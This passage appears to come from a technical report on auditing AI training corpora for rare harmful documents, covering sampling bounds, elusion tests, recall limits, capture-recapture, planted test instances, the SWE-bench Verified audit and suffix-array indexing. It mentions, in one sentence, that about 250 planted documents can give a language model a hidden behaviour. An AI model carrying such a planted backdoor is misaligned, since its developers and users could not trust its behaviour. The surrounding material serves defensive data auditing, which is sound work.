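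| Number of instances to rule out | Readings, perfect reader | Readings, reader who spots 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| 10,000 or more | 30,000 | 37,000 |
| 250 or more | 1.19 million | 1.49 million |
| 10 or more | 25.9 million | 32.4 million |
| 2 or more | 77.6 million | 97.0 million |
| 1 or more | 95 million | Not possible in one reading |

Experimenters have given language models a hidden behaviour with about 250 planted documents, so a developer may well want to rule out that many. This would take one person about ten years of full-time work at a minute a document. Ruling out even one instance would take nearly 800 years, because the auditor would have to read 95% of the documents to have a 95% chance of finding it. The 95 million in the last row is 95% of all 100 million documents, and it matches the number that the filter let through in the invented corpus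 only by coincidence.

The binomial formula is slightly cautious because its upper bound is a little higher than the exact one. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of instances in a sample drawn without replacement. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a sample of 300 sentences from a pool of 70,000 contains no instances. At 97.5% confidence, the exact upper bound is 853 instances in the pool, and the binomial bound is 856. The difference matters only when the sample is a large part of the pool.

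### Readers who miss instances

If a reader recognises a fraction *s* of the instances she reads (her recall, or sensitivity in medicine), the probability that a given instance is both sampled and recognised is *s* × *n*/*N*. The required sample therefore grows by a factor of 1/*s*. With *s* at 0.8, ruling out 250 instances takes a sample of about 1.49 million instead of 1.19 million.

For the strictest claim, that the corpus contains no instances, no sample is large enough if one auditor reads it once. If the corpus holds one instance and she reads all 100 million documents, she finds it with a probability of 80%, which is short of the required 95%. In one reading she can at best rule out two or more instances. A second, equally good reader whose mistakes are independent of hers would raise the joint sensitivity to 96%, and both would then have to read the same sample of about 99 million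 documents. If both tend to miss the same documents, the second reading adds less and may add nothing.

The auditor also has to estimate the reader's sensitivity. If the auditor plants 20 known instances and the reader spots 16, the estimate is 0.8, but a reader with a true sensitivity of 0.6 would spot at least 16 about 5% of the time. At a sensitivity of 0.6, the sample needed to rule out 250 instances grows to almost two million.

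Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the auditor can divide the binomial limit by *s*, provided *s* is a floor that holds for every instance and not just an average. A reader might recognise every protocol written in plain English and none written in laboratory slang, and still score 0.8 on a planted set with four plain-English protocols for every one in slang. If the instances left in the corpus are all in slang, a clean sample from this reader is no evidence that they are absent, however large the sample is.

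### Surveys for animal disease

Vets have dealt with the same difficulties for decades, because a country that wants to export cattle may have to show that its herds are free of a disease. Most surveys used to assume a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, called these assumptions "virtually always invalid" and derived the exact probability of detecting diseased animals with an imperfect test in a finite population. Their program for this, FreeCalc, is still available online from the consultancy AusVet.

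Every such survey begins by fixing a design prevalence, the lowest prevalence it must be able to detect. Green (2025), in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, notes that planning a survey to find the prevalence is circular because it requires some idea of the prevalence. Planners avoid this by choosing a worst case in advance and calculating how many animals they must test to detect it. In a herd of 1,000 with a design prevalence of 1%, the disease would affect at least ten animals, and by the formula above, 259 negative tests are enough to rule that out at 95% confidence if the test is perfect. Christensen, Su and colleagues (2004) define a population as "disease-free" when the prevalence is below the design prevalence.

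A design prevalence of 1% can be realistic for an infectious disease, because one sick cow usually infects others. Web pages also get copied, but a weapons protocol can remain the only one in a corpus indefinitely. A developer who borrows the method therefore can't assume that small numbers are unlikely, and has to justify the tolerated count by the harm that fewer instances could do.

Vets also have to allow for false positives from healthy animals. In Cameron and Baldock's approach, as Green explains it, they keep the hypothesis that the herd is healthy unless the number of positives exceeds a limit called the cutpoint. Raising the cutpoint makes the survey less sensitive, so the sample has to be larger. Green's program searches for the smallest sample and cutpoint that keep the risks of missing disease and of wrongly calling a healthy herd diseased within set limits. It reports an error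 if even testing the whole population would not be enough. It can also treat the test's error rates as uncertain, since treating them as exactly known can make the sample too small.

A cutpoint is of little use when instances are very rare, because any cutpoint would fail one of the two requirements. If a reader wrongly marks one clean document in 1,000, she will produce about 1,190 false positives in 1.19 million readings, while a corpus with 250 instances would add about three true positives. Reading the entire corpus would not help, because at a sensitivity of 0.8 she would find 200 true positives and about 100,000 false positives, and the number of false positives can vary by hundreds through chance.

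*The First Positive* shows how sharply the share of positives that are real depends on the false-positive rate. For a condition that affects one person in 250,000, raising the false-positive rate from zero to 1 in 13,000 lowers that share from 100% to 4.9%. Lowering the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% hardly changes the 4.9% figure. Even if 13,000 healthy people all test negative, the false-positive rate could still be 3 in 13,000 by the rule of three.

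So vets usually check each positive again. USDA APHIS, the US animal-health agency, describes protocols in which a second laboratory confirms or rules out the first result and inspectors may return to the farm for more samples. This brings false positives close to zero, but each further test may also dismiss a real case, and the agency insists that the sample size must allow for this. For the corpus, re-reading 1,190 suspicious documents adds little work to the first 1.19 million readings. If the second reader upholds 90% of the true instances, the combined sensitivity of the two readings drops from 0.8 to 0.72, and ruling out 250 instances takes 1.65 million first readings.

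### Accepting a lot with no defects

Factories use the same sampling scheme to decide whether to accept a delivery. An inspector draws a fixed number of parts from a lot and accepts the lot only if none of them is defective. Engineers call this a zero-acceptance plan, and they call the defect rate it is meant to keep out the limiting quality. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that an audit that certifies fewer than *m* instances because a random sample contained none is a plan of this kind, with a limiting quality of *m* divided by the number of items.

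Quality engineers don't look only at the limiting quality. They also ask how often the plan would accept lots that are better or worse than that. For the audit of 1.19 million documents with a perfect reader, the answer is as follows:

| Instances in the corpus | Probability that the audit finds none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 58 | 50% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 250 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.25% |

A corpus with a few dozen instances will probably pass, so a pass is far from proof that the corpus is empty. A corpus with 100 instances meets the target of fewer than 250 but still fails 70% of the time. The developer bears the risk of such a failure, and one who expects some instances may prefer a plan that allows for finding some in the sample. A plan that allows one and still rules out 250 in the corpus needs about 1.88 million readings.

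If the plan is to report an upper limit whatever the sample shows, each instance found also raises that limit. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's pool of 70,000 sentences, a sample of 300 with no instances gives an upper limit of 853 instances in the pool. The limit rises to 1,287 if the sample contains one instance and to 1,668 if it contains two. If the claim is that the corpus contains no instances at all, one confirmed instance disproves it, and reading a larger sample cannot change that.

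### Clusters and copies

All these figures assume that the auditor draws each document separately, but it's often easier to download a few whole websites. Suppose the invented corpus consists of 100,000 websites with 1,000 pages each, and every page is harmful on 100 of them and no page is harmful on the rest. If she picks three sites at random and reads all 3,000 pages, the chance that she finds nothing harmful is 99.7%. If she had drawn 3,000 pages separately, it would have been only 5%. Her sample is effectively three sites, and finding no harm on three sites shows only, at 95% confidence, that no more than 63% of sites are harmful.

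Diseases cluster in herds in a similar way, so vets set two design prevalences, one for the share of herds that are infected and one for the share of animals infected within an infected herd. AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* first calculates the probability of detecting the disease in one infected herd, then combines the results across herds. For websites, suppose that 0.2% of sites are affected, that half the pages on an affected site are harmful, which again makes 0.1% of all pages, and that the auditor has time to check 3,000 pages.

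| How she chooses 3,000 pages | Probability that she finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 page from each of 3,000 sites | 5% |
| 10 pages from each of 300 sites | 55% |
| 1,000 pages from each of 3 sites | 99.4% |

If she reads ten pages at each site, she needs about 1,500 sites to get back to 5%, which means reading five times as many pages. She will probably see something harmful within the first two or three pages of an affected site, so she learns little from the rest.

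Copies cause another problem, even when documents are drawn one at a time. The table of required readings is for a reader whose mistakes are independent, so that with a sensitivity of 0.8 she is very unlikely to miss all three instances if she meets three. But if all 250 instances are copies of one text, she will probably judge every copy the same way. There is then a 20% chance that she doesn't recognise the text and misses every copy, and no number of readings will bring her chance of missing them all down to 5%.

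Duplicates also affect what the count means. A limit of 250 documents could stand for 250 different protocols or 250 copies of one protocol. If the developer cares about distinct texts, she can remove duplicates before sampling. With 60 million distinct texts, ruling out 250 harmful ones requires reading about 715,000 of them. But removing duplicates doesn't make a text that occurs only once any easier to find.

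### Reading suspect sources more heavily

An auditor who knows where harmful text tends to come from can read fewer documents by concentrating on those sources. Suppose 2 million of the 100 million documents come from sources she distrusts, such as chemistry forums and collections of leaked files, and at least 60% of any instances are in them. If the corpus had 250 instances, at least 150 would be among those 2 million documents. She can rule out 150 or more instances there by reading about 39,500 of them at random and finding none, which is a thirtieth of the 1.19 million documents she would need to read if she sampled the whole corpus evenly.

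This saving depends entirely on the assumption that 60% of the instances are in forums. If all 250 are in the other 98 million documents, she will find nothing, however carefully she reads the forums. Her evidence for the 60% will usually be that earlier searches found most of their instances in forums. But those searches may have concentrated on forums or used terms common there, and the instances they missed may well be elsewhere.

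Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a version that does not depend on such an assumption. The auditor divides the corpus into groups, samples each at whatever rate she likes, calculates a limit for each and adds the limits up, weighted by the size of the groups. The total is valid wherever the instances are, but if every sample is clean it will be higher than the limit from an even sample. Suppose she spends half of 3,000 readings on the suspect 2% of the corpus and half on the rest, and divides the 5% error equally between them. The combined limit is then about 246,000 instances instead of 100,000, because it has to cover the case where all the instances are in the group she sampled most thinly. Uneven sampling is still a sensible way to look for instances, since she is more likely to find one if her suspicions are right. A developer who uses it to report a lower limit should state the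 assumption behind that limit next to the number.

### Looking more than once

The 5% error rate applies to a single planned test. Suppose a corpus holds about 250 instances, and a developer has it audited with a random sample that has a 5% chance of containing none of them. The audit finds an instance, so the developer deletes it, orders a new random sample and tries again. If the developer is willing to try up to five times, the probability that the corpus passes at least once is about 23%, even with a handful of instances removed. Anyone who sees only the last audit will read a pass as 95% confidence that the corpus holds fewer than about 250 instances.

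Changing the plan halfway has a similar effect. Suppose the auditor finds one instance in her 1.19 million readings and then decides to continue to 1.88 million, under the plan that allows one instance. Each plan has a 5% error rate when she chooses it in advance. If she starts with the first plan and switches to the second only when the first fails, a corpus with 250 instances has two chances to pass and does so about 7.6% of the time.

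Developers may also change the filter in response to an audit. A filter adjusted to catch the three documents an audit found will do well on that audit even if it misses others, so Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari want the filter to be final before anyone sees the labels. A developer who learns only that the filter failed still learns something about it, so the next certificate needs either a fresh sample or a rule for repeated testing that the developer set before the first certificate.

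The simplest such rule divides the allowed error among the planned attempts. Five attempts at 1% each keep the total error within 5%, but each audit that aims to rule out 250 instances then needs 1.83 million readings instead of 1.19 million. The required sample grows slowly with the number of tests. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari report that certifying a rate below 1% takes 299 clean items for a single filter and 528 for each of ten filters tested together. Other methods let an auditor check her results after every document and stop whenever she likes, but she has to adopt them before she starts.

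A developer can test several filters without correcting for repeated tests if each filter flags everything that the next looser one flags and more, and he tests them from strictest to loosest, stopping at the first failure. If he wants the loosest filter that keeps the missed share below a target he has already fixed, he uses the last one that passed. He ends up with a filter that misses too much only if the strictest inadequate filter passes its test, and the probability of that is at most 5%, however many filters come after it.

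## What do the items a filter let through reveal about what it missed?

American lawyers faced this question long before AI developers did. When one side in a lawsuit demands documents, the other may have to search millions of emails. Its lawyers use software to select documents likely to be relevant, have people read those, and leave the rest unread. They must persuade their opponents that the unread documents include few relevant ones. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) note in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that courts have penalised parties for missing their stated search targets.

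### The elusion test

The lawyers' usual check is to draw a random sample from the unread documents, which they call an elusion test. Elusion is the share of the unflagged set that consists of missed instances:

elusion = missed instances / (missed instances + correctly passed items).

Elusion is the fraction of unflagged items that have the harmful property. The developer knows exactly how many items are unflagged, so multiplying an upper limit on elusion by that number gives an upper limit on the number of missed instances.

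In the invented corpus, the filter flagged 5 million documents and let 95 million through. If an auditor reads 3,000 random documents from the 95 million and finds no instances, elusion is at most about 0.1% at 95% confidence, by the zero-count formula, so the filter may have missed up to about 94,800 instances. If she finds three, her best estimate is 95,000 missed instances and her upper limit is about 245,000.

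She would need about 5% more readings to get the same limit on missed instances from a sample of the whole corpus, because one in twenty would be of a document the filter had already flagged. Sampling only the unflagged documents saves few readings here because the filter flags so little. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that when a filter flags 80% of a corpus, sampling only the unflagged documents takes a fifth as many readings.

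In legal work the sample size has often been 2,399. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes an "odd fixation" on this number, which comes from the textbook formula for estimating a share to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a share near one half, where the estimate is least precise, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or 2,401, and a correction for the finite size of the collection reduces this by a document or two. One stopping rule also uses the number, ending review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found.

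A margin of two percentage points on 95 million documents is 1.9 million documents, so a developer who reports only this margin has said almost nothing about rare instances. The sample can support a tighter limit because the uncertainty is much smaller when the share of missed instances is near zero. If all 2,399 sampled documents are clean, the upper limit is about 118,600 missed instances.

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, complain that vendors quote a margin of error when they mean only that they drew a random sample of a certain size. Clients then assume that the margin applies to recall, the share of all instances that the search found. The real margin for recall is several times larger. Grossman and Cormack think that a sample of 2,400 may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee that the search succeeded.

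They also object to reviewers who know how someone else classified the documents. They compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answers. An elusion test is prone to this problem because the filter has passed every document in the sample. A reviewer who knows that will expect harmless text and may skim. The auditor can mix in some flagged documents without telling the reviewers which they are.

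### Testing until a sample passes

Lewis and colleagues describe a common routine in legal review. The team works until it seems to have found most relevant documents, then samples the unread ones. Under a rule called "accept on zero", the review ends if the sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise the team adds the sample to the software's training data, resumes the review and draws another sample later.

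As with any repeated audit, each new sample gives the team another chance to pass by luck, even if the retraining has hardly helped. This can be easy to overlook because using every failure to improve the search looks prudent.

Even a single sample causes bias if the team keeps checking it and stops as soon as the result looks good enough. Lewis and colleagues show this for a collection in which every document is relevant and the team wants to find half of them. The team marks ten random documents in advance and stops reading when it reaches the fifth. Its estimated recall is then exactly 50%, but its true recall averages only about 45%. The ten marked documents divide the collection into eleven stretches of equal average length, so the fifth comes, on average, 5/11 of the way through.

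Their remedy is to set a stricter stopping point before the review starts. To be 95% confident of 80% recall, the team has to find all of 14 randomly chosen relevant documents, 28 of 30, or 135 of 158. With a larger sample, the team can leave a larger share unfound, so it stops closer to its 80% target.

### Why reading the flagged documents is not enough

Reviewers find more instances of the harmful property by reading documents a filter flagged than by reading those it let through. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, read samples of what their classifier had flagged. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading flagged documents alone, however many, cannot put an upper bound on the number of instances missed.

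The proof compares two cases. In the first, the unflagged set contains an unknown number of instances, perhaps none. In the second, the flagged documents have the same labels as before, but all 95 million unflagged documents are instances. An auditor who reads only flagged documents sees the same thing in both cases, so she must report the same upper limit in both. In the second case, any limit below 95 million is wrong. If her method is to be right at least 95% of the time whatever the labels are, it must report at least 95 million at least 95% of the time in both cases. Her limit is then just the size of the unflagged set, which she knew before she read anything.

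The theorem is about methods that are valid whatever the labels are, so it has to allow for the second case, even though nobody believes that 95 million web pages, including all the recipes and football results, are weapons-relevant text. An auditor who rules out some possibilities in advance can lower the limit, but the new limit is only as good as her reasons for ruling them out.

Yang and colleagues propose estimating how many relevant documents remain unread by adding up the probabilities of relevance that the ranking software gives them. They report that stopping rules based on such estimates hit a range of recall targets accurately. The method assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 10% of all documents given a probability of 10% are relevant. They concede that such assumptions rarely hold exactly.

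Adding up a classifier's probabilities for the documents it didn't flag may estimate what it missed well enough when the goal is to find 80% of the relevant emails in a lawsuit. For rare instances in a large corpus, tiny errors in the probabilities make a large difference. If a classifier gives each of 95 million unflagged documents a probability of one in a million, the estimate is 95 missed instances, and at one in 100,000 it is 950. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone would have to read millions of documents. If the classifier doesn't recognise some kind of harmful text, it gives that text a low probability, so the documents it misses add almost nothing to the estimate.

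### How many readings any audit needs

The auditor has to read unflagged documents. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method of choosing them works with far fewer readings than a random sample, as long as the audit has to be valid wherever the missed instances are.

They require two things of an audit that certifies fewer than *m* missed instances. If there are *m* or more, it must give the certificate with probability at most δ. If there are none, it must give the certificate with probability at least 1 − β, since otherwise an auditor could meet the first requirement by never certifying anything. For an unflagged set of N<sub>0</sub> documents with no missed instances, any such audit needs on average at least

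(1 − β − δ) × N<sub>0</sub>/*m*

readings of unflagged documents. The auditor may choose each document in the light of what she has read so far, stop when she likes and read the entire flagged set as well. None of this lowers the bound.

The proof works by hiding instances where the auditor doesn't look. Let δ and β both be 5%. On an unflagged set with no instances, she reads T documents on average and certifies the set at least 95% of the time. Now someone turns *m* randomly chosen documents into instances, and she repeats the audit. Until she reads an altered document, she sees the same text as before and makes the same choices, so if she never reads one, she gives the same certificate, which is now false. Each document she reads has an *m*/N<sub>0</sub> chance of being altered, so the chance that she reads any altered document is at most *m*T/N<sub>0</sub>. She therefore gives a false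 certificate with a probability of at least 95% − *m*T/N<sub>0</sub>. This probability must be at most 5%, so T must be at least 0.9 × N<sub>0</sub>/*m*.

The table gives this minimum for the 95 million unflagged documents, next to the size of a simple random sample that must contain no instances.

| Missed instances to rule out | Minimum for any valid audit, on average | Simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
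| 10,000 or more | 8,550 | 28,500 |
| 250 or more | 342,000 | 1.13 million |
| 10 or more | 8.55 million | 24.6 million |
| 1 or more | 85.5 million | 90.3 million |

A better design could at most cut the work to about a third, and it would save almost no work if the claim is that the filter missed no instances at all. Choosing documents adaptively doesn't help much because, until the auditor finds her first instance, she has learned only that some documents are clean.

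The theorem concerns the number of correct judgements, regardless of who makes them or what they cost. If a machine could judge each document correctly for a fraction of a cent, the developer could have it judge all 95 million, but that machine would have been the better filter to start with. Any real machine will also miss some instances.

### Labels that have already improved the filter

A developer who has adjusted the filter to catch the instances an audit found needs a fresh sample to certify it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest dividing the labelled documents in advance, so that developers can study one part freely and leave the other unopened until the filter is final.

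A developer can still choose between filters after seeing the audit, provided that he fixed the candidates beforehand. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, three versions of a filter flag 15%, 30% and 38% of a corpus of 100,000 sentences. The auditor reads 300 of the sentences let through by each version, and all are clean. She can say, with 95% confidence that all three limits hold, that the versions missed at most 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the corpus. If the target is 1%, the developer can choose the version that flags 30%, which meets the target and flags 8,000 fewer sentences than the version that flags 38%.

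### From elusion to recall

Knowing how many instances the filter missed is not yet enough to say how good it is. Recall also depends on how many it found. If people have checked all 5 million flagged documents in the invented corpus and confirmed 400,000 instances, and a sample of 3,000 unflagged documents is clean, recall is at least

400,000 / (400,000 + 94,800),

or about 81%, at 95% confidence.

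Checking 5 million documents takes a lot of work, so the developer will probably sample the flagged set too. If 80 of 1,000 random flagged documents are instances, the estimate is again 400,000 in all, but the lower limit is only about 320,000. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the developer also has to divide it between the two samples, which raises the upper limit on missed instances to about 116,700. The guaranteed recall drops from 81% to about 73%, even though neither sample gives a worse estimate than before.

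The same clean sample of unflagged documents can go with very different limits on recall:

| Confirmed instances in the flagged set | Recall is at least |
|---|---|
| 4,000,000 | 97.7% |
| 400,000 | 81% |
| 40,000 | 30% |
| 4,000 | 4% |
| 400 | 0.4% |

The limit drops because the sample in every row is consistent with up to 94,800 missed instances, which is far more than the filter found when instances are rare. If the filter found only 400, the auditor would have to read almost 3 million items to rule out 95 or more missed instances and bring the limit back to 81%.

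The filter may also be bad. If a corpus of 100 million documents contains 800 instances and the filter flags 5 million documents at random, it will catch about 40 instances and miss about 760, so its recall is about 5%. Yet its elusion is only 0.0008% (760 of the 95 million unflagged documents), and a random sample of 3,000 unflagged documents will contain no instances about 98% of the time. A low elusion rate for a rare property may therefore show little more than that the property is rare.

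Estimating recall directly is hardly easier. According to Yang and colleagues, estimating it to within 5 percentage points requires a random sample that contains about 385 relevant documents. Finding that many would mean reading about 38,500 documents if 1% of the collection is relevant, and about 48 million if there are 800 instances in 100 million documents.

A developer may run a fast word list over the whole corpus, then a slower classifier over the documents that the word list flagged, and delete only what both flag. Overall recall is then the product of the recall at each stage. Grossman and Cormack give an example from legal review in which keywords find 70% of the relevant documents, software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the relevant documents that reach them, so the whole process finds only 42%. They accuse vendors of measuring recall for the software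 alone. For a corpus, the equivalent mistake would be to sample only the documents that the classifier let through and leave out the far larger number that the word list never sent to it.

Whether recall or the number of missed instances matters more depends on the claim. Recall describes the filter, so a developer may want to know it before using the same filter on another corpus. But the model trains on the missed instances, and there can be many of them even when recall is high. A filter that catches 4 million instances and misses 94,800 has a recall of nearly 98%, but its output contains far more instances than the lottery's.

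### Planted instances

When real instances are too rare to sample, a developer can make or collect some and see whether the filter catches them. If the filter judges each document separately, the developer can test it on weapons protocols outside the corpus and get the same result as if they had been added to it. But human readers would read a folder of test documents more carefully than usual, so an auditor who tests them has to mix the planted documents in with ordinary ones.

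If the filter flags 95 of 100 planted documents, its recall for documents of that kind is at least about 90% at 95% confidence. At the best estimate of 95%, finding 400,000 confirmed instances in the flagged set suggests that the filter missed about 21,000.

That conclusion requires the planted documents to resemble the real ones. Suppose all 100 planted documents were clean digital text, but some of the real instances are scans with garbled characters, and the filter catches only 20% of those. If 390,000 of the 400,000 confirmed instances are clean text and 10,000 are scans, the filter missed about 20,500 clean documents and 40,000 scans. The total is about 60,500, nearly three times the estimate. Scans make up only 2.5% of what the filter found, so the developer could easily have left them out of the test.

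The flagged set contains realistic examples to plant, but only ones that this filter can recognise. If exact copies of them were planted, any filter that treats identical documents alike would have a recall of 100%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require a random sample from all relevant items, including ones that the filter missed. Such a sample is hard to get when instances are rare, which is why developers resort to planting.

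A developer can make the test harder by altering known instances. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a stress test in which a fixed procedure produces several variants of each relevant item, such as paraphrases, misspellings or text with scanning errors. The auditor counts an item as an escape if the filter lets any of its variants through. With 300 randomly chosen items and no escapes, the escape rate is at most 1.2% at 97.5% confidence. They stress that this bound holds only for the kinds of variants that the procedure produces. For example, a filter that catches every misspelled version of a protocol may still miss a Portuguese translation of it.

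Planted instances are most useful for showing that a filter is bad. If it misses 40 of 100 planted documents that any competent reader would recognise as harmful, the developer knows it needs work. But a filter that catches all 100 may still miss kinds of harmful text that nobody thought to plant.

### Capture-recapture with two detectors

Another way to estimate what a filter missed comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some again. The fewer marked fish in the second catch, the more fish the lake probably holds.

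For a corpus, two detectors take the place of the two catches. Detector A finds 200 confirmed instances, detector B finds 150, and 100 of these are the same documents. B thus found half of A's instances. If it also found half of all instances, its 150 imply a total of 300:

total = 200 × 150 / 100 = 300.

A and B together found 250 different documents, so about 50 escaped both. Chance variation in the overlap makes the total uncertain by about 25 either way.

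This takes little work, since nobody has to read any unflagged documents. It works only if B is as likely to find an instance that A missed as one that A found. In practice, some instances are easy for both detectors and others are hard for both. Suppose the corpus contains 400 instances. Independent detectors that find 200 and 150 of them would share about 75, which gives the right total. If both do well on blatant protocols and badly on veiled ones, they may share 100 instead, and the estimate is again 300. Together they have then found 250 instances, so the developer believes 50 are left when there are 150.

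The estimate leaves out any instances that neither detector can find. If neither can read text inside images, and the corpus also contains 300 protocols in images, then A, B and their overlap stay the same. The estimate is therefore still 50 missed instances, while the true number is 350. The range of 25 either way doesn't cover this error because it allows only for chance.

The estimate is most misleading when the detectors agree perfectly. If A and B each find the same 200 documents, the formula gives a total of 200, with none missed. This could mean that both detectors are excellent, or that they were trained on the same examples. Language models from different companies learn from much the same public text, so they may well share blind spots. When a screening finds only two suspect items, as in the experiment that screened 700 harassment prompts for chemical and biological content, the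 overlap is too small for an estimate.

Detectors can also overlap too little. If A works mainly on English text and B mainly on Chinese, they will find few of the same items, and the formula will overestimate the total. This is safer than an underestimate for a developer who wants to claim absence, but few pairs of detectors differ this much in what they find.

The combined recall of two detectors, A and B, depends on A's recall and on the share of A's misses that B catches, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call B's incremental coverage. If each detector has 90% recall and their errors are independent, together they reach 99%. If B catches only 30% of A's misses, they reach 93%. To measure incremental coverage, the auditor needs a random sample of real instances, but can test B only on the ones A misses, and a better A misses fewer. If A has 90% recall, a sample of 200 leaves only about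 20. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore recommend incremental coverage for finding out what each detector contributes, but for the overall guarantee they prefer to directly count the instances that all detectors missed.

A random sample of the whole corpus can serve as a second catch that is independent of the filter by design, because an instance is equally likely to be drawn whether or not the filter flags it. But when instances are rare, the sample will probably contain few or none. If 100 million documents include 800 instances, a random sample of 3,000 documents has about a 2% chance of containing any.

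### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows what one can conclude when auditors look where they expect to find flaws. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model reads the description of a fault and changes the program, and automatic tests check whether the change is correct. When OpenAI put the set together in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. That review is the filter, the 500 problems are what it let through, and an instance is a flawed problem.

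By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They judged 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) to be flawed. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. The remaining 7 had other faults.

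This shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed, which refutes any claim that none are. The original review removed at most 1,199 flawed problems and missed at least 82, so its recall was at most 1,199 / (1,199 + 82), or about 94%.

The 59.4%, however, applies only to problems that o3 often failed. Models tend to fail problems whose tests reject correct solutions, so the auditors looked where such flaws were most likely. There is therefore no reason to expect the same rate among the other 362 problems, which an estimate of 297 flawed problems in the whole set would assume. From the audit alone, any number of the 362 could be flawed, so even if the auditors were right to clear the other 56 problems they examined, the flawed share of the whole set could be anywhere from 16.4% to 88.8%.

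Some evidence suggests that the 362 are better. They passed the same expert review, although 82 flawed problems passed it too. Stronger evidence is that o3 solved them consistently, which is hard to do if the tests reject correct work. But a model may pass an unfair test because it saw the official solution during training. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a required detail missing from the description.

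Choosing problems to audit because models failed them also tends to miss the opposite flaw, tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass and the problem looks easy. The audit of SWE-bench Verified did not list this flaw as a separate category. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that in a later audit of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers named it as the most common issue for 9.4% of all tasks.

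A small elusion test would have revealed far more about the 362 problems. If engineers had examined 50 of them at random and found all 50 sound, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most 20 of the 362 were flawed. Together with the 82 known flawed problems, that would have put the share of flawed problems in the full set between 16.4% and 20.4%, assuming again that the 56 cleared problems are sound. This would have added about a third to the work. OpenAI didn't need the test to explain why models were failing, but anyone who wants to keep using the 362 problems does need it.

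In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter marked 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious. Engineers judged 249 of these broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken, which are 34% and 27% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, which is between the two results. Both percentages count all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, but OpenAI reports no check of them. If a tenth of those tasks were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%.

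## Can every item be searched?

Sampling leaves most of a corpus unread, but a computer can search all of it. If the 100 million documents in the invented corpus average 5,000 characters each, they total about 500 gigabytes, which one large machine can index in less than a day. A search for a phrase then takes seconds and covers every document. But an automated search finds only items that contain a particular string of characters, match a listed image or score above some threshold, and it misses instances in any other form.

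### Indexes for exact text

Scanning 500 gigabytes for every query would be slow, so search programs index the text in advance. The simplest such index is a suffix array. The word "banana" has six suffixes, one starting at each letter. In alphabetical order they are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana, and the suffix array stores their starting positions in that order. The suffixes that begin with "an" (ana and anana) are next to each other, so the program can count the occurrences of "an" by finding where that block starts and ends. It finds each end by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. Even for a trillion characters, this takes only about 40 steps per end.

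Infini-gram, a search engine that Jiacheng Liu and others released in 2024, uses suffix arrays. Storing all the positions makes its index six times as large as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more compact version based on the FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search genomes. This version keeps only every 32nd position. It replaces the text with the letter that comes before each suffix, in the sorted order of the suffixes. With a $ to mark the end of the word, "banana" becomes "annb$aa". Identical letters tend to end up together, so the result is easy to compress, and the program can reconstruct the original from it.

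The search runs backwards through the query. To look for "nan" in "banana", the program starts with the suffixes that begin with the query's last letter, "n", which are "na" and "nana". Both have an "a" before them, so "an" occurs twice. One of the two suffixes that begin with "an" has an "n" before it and the other has a "b", so "nan" occurs once. The number of steps depends on the length of the query and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

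Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three early-2025 crawls from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and they calculate that 75 such machines would have needed 19 hours. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. Counting the occurrences of a string takes less than half a second for up to ten characters and up to 25 seconds for 1,000. Their comparison with earlier systems shows how much storage the compression saves. The last column applies their ratios to the invented corpus.

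| Type of index | Most text indexed by mid-2025 | Index size relative to the text | Index for 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix automaton | 1.3 terabytes | 29 times | 14.5 terabytes |
| Suffix array (infini-gram) | 12 terabytes | 6 times | 3 terabytes |
| Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine | 35 terabytes | about 2 times | 1 terabyte |
| FM-index (infini-gram mini) | 46 terabytes | 0.44 times | 0.22 terabytes |

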